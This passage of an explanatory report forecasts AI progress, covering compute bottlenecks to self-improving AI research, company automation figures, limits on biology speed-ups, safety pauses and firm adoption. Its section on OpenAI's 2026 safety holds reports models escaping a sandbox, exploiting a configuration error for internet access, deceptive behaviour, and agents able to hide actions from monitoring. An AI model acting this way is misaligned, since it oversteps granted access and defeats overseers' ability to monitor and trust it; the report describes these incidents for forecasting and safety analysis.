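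Diminishing returns alone are not enough to support their case. According to a summary by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, a 2024 study by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found that returns to research may be high enough for an explosion, though the evidence was mixed. Computing power is therefore the more important obstacle. Epoch AI, whose newsletter published Erdil's essay, pointed to an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to an exponent of −0.4. It argued that if AI research were similar, a software explosion would die down before efficiency improved tenfold.

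Forethought replies that factories are a poor guide to AI research. Economists estimate these exponents from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. Factory data also measure the effect of adding workers, but automated researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. The median guess of eight AI researchers in one survey was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they concern the effect of better researchers, which the manufacturing estimates leave out.

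Forethought also argues that research needs experiments, and that computing power is only a means to run them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same computing power. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that better algorithms do not increase their number. Forethought responds that the number of these near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, yet algorithms kept improving. This is evidence against a strict limit on progress, but the number of researchers grew over the same period, which may have made up for the shortage of experiments.

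Forethought gives most weight to the argument that some routes to better AI don't need experiments that use a lot of computing power. A company might extrapolate from small experiments, design better experiments, or improve the software tools around an existing model. In the production function, a shortage of one input holds back all progress. But if only one of these routes has to work, the bottleneck objection holds only if computing power limits all of them. Forethought presents the routes as possibilities and gives no evidence of how much progress each would allow.

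Forethought concludes that the exponent for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite these limits, software improvements alone will raise effective training compute (computing power combined with algorithmic efficiency) at least 100,000-fold in under a year. The estimate comes from a rough research note and relies partly on the judgement that a maximum speed-up below 30-fold seems implausible, which a sceptic could reject.

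The two sides disagree less about the early stages than their conclusions suggest. Even the manufacturing exponent allows progress to become more than five times faster, so a year's progress could take about nine weeks. This pace would not last, because ideas get harder to find while the limit stays in place. But a forecaster interested in the automated coder or the first explosive effect may care more about the early speedup than about whether it continues through a 100,000-fold increase. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* traces Erdil and Besiroglu's strongest disagreement with the AI Futures Project to a quantity that has no historical analogue and that nobody can yet measure.

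### Two estimates that contradict each other

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements in AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then estimated the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ), from how the companies changed their mix of labour and computing power as prices changed. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

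In the basic model, the estimated elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers is 2.58. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as they would if one could replace the other. The second model measures the number of near-frontier experiments instead of computing power. Each experiment became more expensive relative to wages because training runs grew so large, yet companies still shifted their spending towards experiments. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

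Whitfill and Wu show that if the inputs are substitutes, an explosion is plausible when returns to research are high enough. If the inputs are complements, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

The data cannot settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that their estimate for experiments could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much. Epoch later estimated that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. The definitions may differ, but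 such a large gap shows how little outsiders know about the most important input.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better experiment, in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. It suggests using AI labour to make the experiment cheaper. Until a company runs it and publishes the result, forecasters have little reason to rely entirely on either row of signs.

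### Data, stubborn tasks and training time

Data could also slow the loop. Chan and colleagues report a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Training on tasks that a program can check relieves the shortage. AI research includes many such tasks, since an agent can change an algorithm and measure whether a model trains faster. Biology may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback from the real world. Forecasters therefore have a reason to expect AI research to speed up before other fields do.

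Some research tasks may resist automation for a long time. Under Amdahl's law, if people must still do 10 percent of the work at today's speed, research can go at most ten times faster, and if they must do 1 percent, at most a hundred times faster. The limit therefore keeps rising only if the human share keeps shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as complements, with better technology both making AI labour cheaper and shrinking the share of tasks that only humans can do. If each one percent improvement in technology cut the human-only share by half a percent, doubling the technology would reduce a 10 percent share to about 7 percent. If the share didn't shrink at all, cheaper AI labour would soon do little to speed up research.

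Chan and colleagues think tasks that are hard to automate need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. They argue this in a theoretical paper in which AI automates research on both software and hardware, and they acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will be hardest to automate. Choosing what to study may be one of them. AI agents fell short at it in their versions of two research papers, which the papers' original authors rejected.

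Training a new model can take three months or more, and adding researchers does not automatically shorten that time. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence on how much this will matter. One workaround is to improve an existing model repeatedly after its initial training. Another is to train more efficiently, so that a model reaches the same ability sooner. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train the same model in half the time or a better one in the same time, but it cannot get the full benefit of both.

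By the ninth doubling in the 17-month calculation, software quality would be doubling in about 16 days, roughly a sixth of the length of a three-month training run. Progress could be that fast only if most improvements did not have to wait for a new model to be trained from scratch.

### When the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues bring these frictions into a single condition. They describe each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a company needs half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability, and let *C* be AI capability. Better algorithms affect the rate of new discoveries in two ways. They can make further discoveries easier or harder to find, and they can produce more capable AI that does better research. To get the strength of the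 second route, one multiplies the elasticities of its two links. Progress accelerates without more staff or computing power if

$$\varepsilon_{\text{discovery},A} + \varepsilon_{\text{discovery},C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

If the sum is above 1, a one percent improvement in algorithms speeds up discovery by more than one percent. With hypothetical elasticities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the sum is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and progress fades without new inputs. If AI becomes more useful in research and the second elasticity rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the sum is 1.12 and progress accelerates.

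Cunningham and colleagues estimate where companies are now by measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Their estimates imply that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They put the return to research at about 1, so for the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must roughly double research productivity, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

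They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers reported a fourfold increase in productivity. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold increase is about 9 percent per point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. At that rate, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises research productivity by only about half, so the loop adds to progress but cannot keep accelerating it alone.

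This comparison is too rough to rule out an acceleration soon. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and if the true factor were 2, each point would add only about 4 percent. But a higher return to research would lower the threshold, to about 8 percent at 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite. The 9 percent is also an average over 16 points. If productivity doubled during the first ten points and again during the last six, each of those six added about 12 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising.

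Using this index reintroduces the gap between test scores and real work, because a new model can gain a point by doing better on benchmarks that have little to do with running an AI laboratory. A direct test would randomly assign researchers an older or a newer model and compare what they achieve.

Cunningham and colleagues then separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce value in the rest of the economy. The condition for the loop depends only on narrow capabilities. AI could therefore accelerate AI research while getting better only slowly at running a business or dealing with a difficult client, particularly if data on those skills is lacking.

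Even the narrow acceleration could be brief. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the computing power that process needs by a factor of a thousand, the total falls by only about half. Some algorithms also have a limit on how much they can improve. Code that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can at most become twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and they expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources. A company could therefore report a large speed-up in one part of its research shortly before progress in that part runs out.

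### What the companies report about themselves

The main evidence on how far automation has gone comes from AI companies. Every figure in this table is self-reported.

| Measure | Figure | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" at Anthropic | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August 2026 | AI systems helped to rate the work |
| Share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI | Low single digits in January 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Writing code is only part of research |
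| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About eight times as many lines in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | More lines may not mean more progress |
| Research decisions in which Claude did better than human researchers | 50% for 2025 models, 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Does not show how much the better decisions helped |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing used to run coding AI internally | Grew 100-fold in six months, reported July 2026 | Measures use, and the starting share is unknown |

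The first row comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index runs from 0, where AI isn't involved, to 5, where AI works without any human. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, but none was at level 5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, far fewer than the millions of expert researchers in the estimate for OpenAI.

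Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype that draws on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work carries risks. The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26 percent that Claude leads took no time and everything else stayed the same, research would go only 1.35 times faster. Any larger gain would have to come from the tasks that people and AI do together.

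METR's assessment of Anthropic, summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, comes closer to measuring speed. METR estimates that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. It thinks AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and it found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away.

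This is stronger evidence than the companies' own figures because outsiders made the assessment. But the public cannot check most of what persuaded them. Anthropic redacted the material to keep it from helping competitors, and METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The doubling also doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, which would require acceleration with staff and computing power held fixed.

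The doubling also doesn't show how far the acceleration can go. Suppose AI has made research labour four times as productive, as Anthropic's engineers reported. The production function then predicts that progress is 1.6 times as fast with an exponent of −1, 1.8 times with −0.4, and twice as fast with 0. All three fit inside METR's interval, although an exponent of −1 limits the speed-up to 2 and an exponent of 0 implies no maximum. The doubling is therefore good evidence that the loop has started, but poor evidence against a compute limit.

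### What a fast loop would change outside the company

A fast loop would bring forward events that depend mainly on software. The clearest example is the automated coder, which would probably arrive before the loop reached full speed, since coding is part of AI research. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman at mathematics and cyberattacks long before it is superhuman at everything. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect a narrow acceleration to help most with tasks that a computer can check, such as long-standing mathematical puzzles and computational chemistry.

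If AGI means matching professionals in every occupation, reaching it depends crucially on whether progress in narrow areas spreads to other work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system developed only to improve benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps learning after release, which could quickly produce broad progress. Without such an algorithm, Reed's argument would also apply to the automated researchers, which could become excellent at AI research but remain mediocre at jobs they had never practised.

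A fast loop would help less with experiments outside the computer. Suppose it delivers ten years of software progress in one year, and the resulting AI designs a drug that needs a five-year trial. The trial ends six years from now instead of fifteen because the design arrives nine years sooner, but the trial itself still takes five years. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time.

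They also point out that slow integration can delay the benefits of a fast loop more than its dangers. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

The outside world can slow the loop. If progress depends on more computing power, the company has to earn or borrow money, buy chips and find somewhere to put them. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Higher revenue from better AI could pay for more chips and restart a stalled acceleration, but this larger loop would be limited by how quickly customers pay and builders finish data centres.

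## Estimating the time that experiments, safety testing and adoption take

Once an AI company has a system that matches skilled people, scientists still have to run physical experiments, the company has to make the system safe enough to release, and other firms have to start using it. A forecaster has to estimate separately how long each of these will take.

### Amodei's case for ten times faster biology

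*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, estimates how much AI could speed up science. Amodei, who used to work in biology and neuroscience, imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person and runs as millions of copies. It has no body, but it can direct people and control laboratory equipment.

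Amodei thinks the intelligence of such a system would be valuable despite missing data and social obstacles, but he doesn't expect it to transform the world within days. He starts from a question economists ask about any input: how much more would we produce if we added a little of it and changed nothing else? An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei calls the gain from adding intelligence the marginal return to intelligence, and he guesses that five factors will limit it.

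| Limiting factor | Why more intelligence may not help | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells, animals, machines and people take time to respond, and one experiment often builds on another | A cancer cure may have a minimum development time |
| Need for data | Some questions require measurements that nobody has made | Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them |
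| Intrinsic complexity | Some systems are chaotic, so nobody can predict them far ahead | Three bodies in space that attract one another |
| Constraints from humans | Laws and habits are hard to change, and some experiments would harm people | Legal requirements for clinical trials |
| Physical laws | No design can break them | The speed of light |

He expects these factors to hold AI back most at first. Over time, AI would find ways around many of them, for example by developing a cell test that replaces an animal experiment.

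Amodei estimates that biology has about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often, because they seem to depend more on talent than on long experiments. The same few researchers often make several of them. Some could have come much earlier, since biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could work on them at the same time. At ten times the current rate, 50 to 100 years of progress would fit into 5 to 10 years. Amodei is very sceptical that 100 years could fit into one, because some experiments have to follow others and each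 takes time.

Amodei calls his predictions guesses, and his CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because we now know which observation from the 1980s mattered. Biologists made many others that led to nothing useful, and an AI system would have had to test many of them to find the right one.

Some readers on LessWrong thought Amodei's essay was too cautious. They argued that AI would keep improving after it matched the best humans, and that it could put far more intellectual work into getting around each obstacle than our whole civilisation has so far. Amodei had partly anticipated this in a footnote, accepting that AI would probably keep getting smarter but expecting other factors to limit the effect. They disagree about whether greater intelligence can keep reducing the number of experiments a project needs and the time each one takes, and nobody can measure that yet.

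Amodei's 5 to 10 years also start only when powerful AI exists. A forecaster who accepts his estimate and expects powerful AI in 2030 should therefore expect biology to be transformed between 2035 and 2040.

### Which parts of a research project speed up

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) estimated how much AI could speed up each task in biomedical research. They divided a project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the results, of which only carrying out the experiment is physical. They collected 20 estimates from 16 publications of how much AI or automation had sped up research or similar work.

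Most of the estimates were either below 3 or very high, meaning above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for cognitive ones. Hebenstreit and colleagues used the low group to represent AI as it was in 2025, with a speed-up of 2 for both kinds of task. They used the high group to represent a future AI that needs little or no supervision, with a speed-up of 25 for physical tasks and 100 for cognitive ones. Their formula is a version of Amdahl's law:

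$$\text{research time} = \frac{\text{compressible time}}{\text{speed-up}} + \text{incompressible time}$$

One example is a 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of physical work. Three of the physical months can't be shortened because cells or animals need that long to grow. With the AI of 2025, the cognitive work takes 12 months and the rest of the physical work takes 4.5, so the project takes 12 + 4.5 + 3 = 19.5 months and is 1.8 times faster. With the future AI, it takes 0.24 + 0.36 + 3 = 3.6 months and is ten times faster.

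That matches Amodei's factor of ten, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that only three months are incompressible. If six months were incompressible, the project would take about 6.5 months and go 5.6 times faster. If all 12 months of physical work were incompressible, it would go only 2.9 times faster. Hebenstreit and colleagues expect smaller gains in research on whole animals, where the waits are longer.

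The high speed-ups are also less certain than they look, because many come from a single step under favourable conditions. One AI system took 8 minutes to write a Wikipedia-style article that would take a human editor 10 to 40 hours. A speed-up of about 100-fold comes from one doctoral student's account of repeating years of work in a week on a robotic platform.

Reported laboratory speedups often come from running many experiments at once, which does little to shorten the wait for each result. One automated chemistry system completed 688 experiments in eight days by running up to 16 at once. A chemist working by hand would need about half a day for each, so the system was roughly 40 times faster. But if it was always running 16, each experiment still took about four and a half hours, or roughly half a working day. The system would therefore greatly speed up a set of independent experiments,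 but would hardly speed up a series in which each experiment depends on the previous result.

Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to compare the figures for future AI with projects they had led, which had taken 72 months on average. All seven who answered the question on experiment design thought a 100-fold speed-up was too high. Seven of the eight thought the same about generating hypotheses, and seven thought a 25-fold speed-up was too high for carrying out experiments. The sample is small, and the researchers may have had today's tools in mind, but lower speed-ups would change the estimate a lot. If future AI made cognitive work only 5 times faster and compressible physical work only 3 times faster, the 36-month project would take 10.8 months, a 3.3-fold speed-up.

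The researchers found large speed-ups more plausible for writing papers and getting ethics approval. Part of the delay in both tasks is waiting for other people. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours per round. A hundredfold speed-up would cut that to little more than a day, which would require journals to change how they work. All eight researchers thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would be at least a moderate limit.

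### How long trials take

AI can shorten drug discovery without shortening the trials that follow. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a company that reported finding a candidate drug for pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, in 18 months instead of at least five or six years. The candidate was then ready for preclinical testing, which comes before any trial in patients.

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a large trial to tell whether it is worth taking. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients. Regulators also approve very effective treatments faster, and they approved the mRNA vaccines against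 COVID-19 in nine months.

If AI designs much better drugs, Amodei thinks each could take about a year from start to finish. A few attempts would then fit into his 5 to 10 years. The minimum time for a series of trials that build on one another is

$$\text{number of rounds} \times \text{time per round}.$$

Three one-year rounds take three years, but three five-year rounds take 15, too long for even the slower end of his range.

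The COVID-19 vaccines were unusually quick to test because the virus was so common that enough people in the trials caught it within months. When a drug has a larger effect, researchers can run a smaller trial and sometimes stop it early, but a short trial will still miss a side effect that takes five years to appear. Drugs against ageing are even harder to test, and Amodei suggests that they may need a biomarker, a measurement such as a blood test that stands in for the final result. A drug that AI designs to improve the biomarker may fail to make anyone live longer, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Amodei acknowledges this problem and specifies a biomarker that nobody can game in this way.

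A forecaster should estimate how many rounds of testing a treatment needs and how long its benefits and harms would take to appear in patients. Trials might add one or two years to the forecast for a vaccine during an epidemic, but they could easily add ten for a drug that slows ageing, even if AI designs the drug within hours.

### OpenAI's safety holds in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models for safety reasons, and it also cancelled a release. These holds provide some of the first real data on how long safety problems delay AI.

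The first pause became public in August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, and that the company had moved resources towards safety. According to Axios, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

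The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's announcement that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

| Hold | What OpenAI stopped | Length | How it ended |
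|---|---|---|---|
| August pause | Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
| September pause | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release planned for October | About seven weeks from the announcement to the next Astra model | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

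OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done. OpenAI had planned the release for October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new Astra model, depending on the exact planned date.

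A hold on release need not delay capability, because a company can keep improving a model that the public can't use. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 percent higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. Progress evidently continued during the holds, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much further it would have got without them.

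The training pauses probably did delay capability. The September pause also stopped OpenAI from using its best models internally, including for research. If the company made no progress during the two weeks in August and the 11 days in September, it lost 25 days. If time horizons double every four months, that delay would make its models' horizons about 13 percent shorter than they would otherwise have been. The true loss is probably smaller, because people could still analyse results and plan experiments.

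Later holds may be longer or more frequent. Suppose a company has *n* holds a year, each lasting *w* weeks, and each stops a share *c* of its progress. It then advances at

$$1 - \frac{n \times w \times c}{52}$$

of its normal speed. With four three-week holds that each stop three quarters of progress, the speed is 83 percent of normal. A milestone that would have taken three years takes about 3.6. In 2026, by this measure, OpenAI's two training pauses reduced its speed for the year by at most 7 percent.

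The problems behind the pauses persist. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that agents could have used a weakness in OpenAI's internal system to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

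OpenAI also cut off its models' internet access before it resumed training. This could matter more for forecasts than the lost days, because a model without internet access can't practise on real websites. If the restriction lasts, a system will have to use simulated sites to learn skills such as booking travel, or learn them after release. A company that also delays release will get feedback from real users later.

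A forecast of when some company first reaches a milestone needs less adjustment for pauses, because a pause at OpenAI doesn't stop its competitors. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no slowdowns, but a pause would delay them by its full length only if it covered all the leading companies.

### Why factories waited decades for electric motors

The electrification of factories shows that integrating a technology can take much longer than installing it. Before electricity, a steam engine turned a long shaft that ran through the factory, and belts connected the shaft to each machine. When owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shaft and belts. This saved some fuel but didn't change where the machines stood or how the work was done.

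The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order they were used, build lighter factories on a single floor, and stop one machine without stopping the others. According to Paul David's history of electrification, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and only slightly more than half by about 1920.

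Factory owners had good reasons to wait. Electricity was expensive at first, few engineers knew how to design a factory around it, and tearing down factories that still worked would have wasted money. If factories last 40 years and owners switch designs only when they replace one, half of the factories still have the old design after 20 years, even if everybody agrees the new one is better.

This last cause of delay is much weaker for AI, because a firm can subscribe to a language model without replacing a building and can cancel the next month if the results are poor. The need to redesign work is more relevant to AI. An insurer that uses AI to write claim decisions in seconds gains little if each decision then waits three weeks for a manager's signature. To gain more, it has to decide which claims need a manager's approval and who is responsible when the AI makes a mistake.

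### How quickly firms are adopting AI

Census Bureau surveys found that about 18 percent of American firms used AI in November 2025 and 22 percent in July 2026. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of use (the share of firms that use the technology divided by the share that don't) grow at a constant rate. The odds of using AI rose from 0.22 to 0.28 in eight months, or 46 percent a year. At that rate, half of firms would use AI by late 2029 and 90 percent by late 2035.

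A curve fitted to only two readings is unreliable. The published shares are rounded, and rounding alone could put the date when half of firms use AI anywhere between early 2029 and early 2031. The share also counts a bakery with five employees and a bank with 50,000 as one firm each, so it is a poor measure of how much of the economy's work involves AI.

Large companies have gone further. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40 percent of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit had not risen. Companies may be installing AI faster than they are redesigning their work around it, or AI agents may not be good enough yet to raise profits. The survey results are consistent with either explanation.

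AI companies' revenue suggests much faster adoption. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026 (The Straits Times, *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO*, 2026). By November, it was running at $81 billion a year (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, 2026). But quarterly growth had slowed to about 50 percent in the third quarter, after revenue had more than doubled in each of the previous two (Grandhi, *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, 2026).

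The revenue and Census figures are compatible because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from a small number of heavy users, who can spend more without changing the share of firms that use AI. Grandhi reports that nearly 12,000 customers each spend more than $100,000 a year with Anthropic, up from about 950 a year earlier. They provided 74 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $1 million each in six months. According to Anthropic's prospectus, as described in Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026), these customers include more than half of the Fortune 500.

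Revenue is therefore better evidence of how much the leading adopters use AI, while the Census figure is better evidence of how widely AI has spread. Neither measures how much AI has increased economic output. Anthropic's revenue of $81 billion is less than 0.1 percent of world output, which is more than $100 trillion a year. Another twelvefold rise would bring it to no more than about 1 percent. AI may be worth much more to its users than they pay for it, but some of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who are still experimenting and may stop.

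### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

Unlike an electric motor, a capable AI system might help a firm reorganise by studying how the firm works, writing the missing software and training the staff. Anthropic's revenue gives this some support, since Grandhi reports that more than 80 percent of it in the third quarter came from models released in the previous six months. Customers that already use AI evidently switch to better models within months. Much of the adoption delay may therefore occur only once, when a firm first reorganises, and firms that have already done so could put a far more capable system to work quickly.

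Switching models is easy, however, when the new one does the same job as the old one. If a bank replaces one coding model with another, its programmers carry on much as before. But if a new system can run the whole department, the bank has to reorganise again and decide what happens to the programmers and who is responsible for failures. AI can draft a reorganisation plan in an hour, but it can't make the directors or the regulator approve it. McKinsey's survey contains no evidence yet that better models have shortened this stage.

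New firms might not need to wait for existing ones to adopt AI. If AI-run companies started with 1 percent of a market of constant size and tripled their sales every year, they would have half of it after about 3.6 years. If they only doubled their sales every year, it would take about 5.6 years. Such growth is possible for products that reach customers over the internet, since Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year. An AI-run airline would also have to obtain planes, licences and landing slots, so tripling its sales every year would be much harder.

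The adoption delay in a market is roughly the time existing firms take to reorganise or the time new firms take to enter and grow, whichever is shorter. If existing accounting firms need ten years, but AI-run competitors could get licences in two years and win half the market in another 3.6, a forecaster should use about six years. For a public hospital or court that needs ten years to reorganise, the forecaster should still use ten, because a new competitor can't take over its work.

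## Scoring bottleneck arguments against past predictions

Estimates of how long AI needs to learn a skill, pass safety tests or spread through an industry depend partly on judgement. People have made such estimates for years, and some of the dates they predicted have now passed. Their record gives a rough idea of how far to trust a new bottleneck argument, or a claim that a bottleneck will soon disappear.

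### A rule for scoring

A prediction can fail or come true for reasons its author never considered. A forecaster can allow for this by scoring each prediction in four steps:

1. Count the prediction only if it has a date, and keep its exact wording.
2. Name the mechanism it relied on, such as a shortage of data from real roads.
3. Record what had happened by the date.
4. Ask whether that mechanism caused the outcome.

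A prediction can come true even if the reason given for it is wrong. Suppose someone said in 2016 that hospitals would still need radiologists in 2021 because software would never read scans well. Hospitals did still need them, but that person's reason was wrong if software learned to read scans well and hospitals kept hiring radiologists for other reasons.

The table applies the rule to ten predictions. Two have no date, so they get no score, but people on both sides of the debate treat them as tests.

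| Prediction | Due | Outcome | Bearing on real-world feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford (2016): driverless cars in ride services, in high volume | 2021 | Missed | Strong, because finding rare errors took years of driving |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist (2018): no driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and destination in a major US city | Until 2032 | Waymo runs such a service, with remote human help | Strong, because the bottleneck may have eased sooner than he expected |
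| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer (2016): AI better than radiologists | 2021 | Hospitals still hire radiologists | Partial, because demand also mattered |
| Panel of AI experts: 14% on a hard coding test | By 2026 | 33% | None, concerns tests only |
| METR's trend, extended in late 2025: a 16-hour time horizon | End of 2026 | At least 16 hours by May 2026 | None, concerns tests only |
| Metaculus users (July 2026): 15% chance that a bot wins the summer forecasting cup | September 2026 | A bot won | Indirect, because bots can practise on past events |
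| Narayanan and Kapoor (2025): AI will not clearly beat trained people at geopolitical forecasting | None | Roughly level in 2026 | Indirect, because they relied on unpredictability |
| Narayanan and Kapoor (2025): nor at persuading people to act against their own interest | None | No direct test | Indirect, for the same reason |
| *AI 2027* (2025): pace of progress during 2025 | End of 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace | Weak, because the measures mix many causes |
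| Anthropic (2025): AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Early 2027 | Pending | Unknown |

### Driverless cars

Carmakers made many confident promises about self-driving cars in the 2010s. In 2016, Ford promised high volumes of fully autonomous cars for ride services by 2021. In 2017, General Motors planned to launch a large robotaxi service in 2019. In April 2019, Tesla's Elon Musk predicted that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year. None of this happened on time, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

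These promises assumed that a good demonstration was nearly a finished product. Karpathy, formerly of Tesla, recalls an essentially perfect Waymo ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. Waymo began removing safety drivers from its cars only in 2020. Its commercial fleet grew from roughly 600 vehicles to about 2,000 in the five years to August 2025, or about 27 percent a year. Second Thoughts pointed out in 2025 that Waymo still did not offer rides on freeways or in snow.

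A shortage of vehicles doesn't explain the slow growth. In 2018 Waymo made deals for up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans, many times more than it has used.

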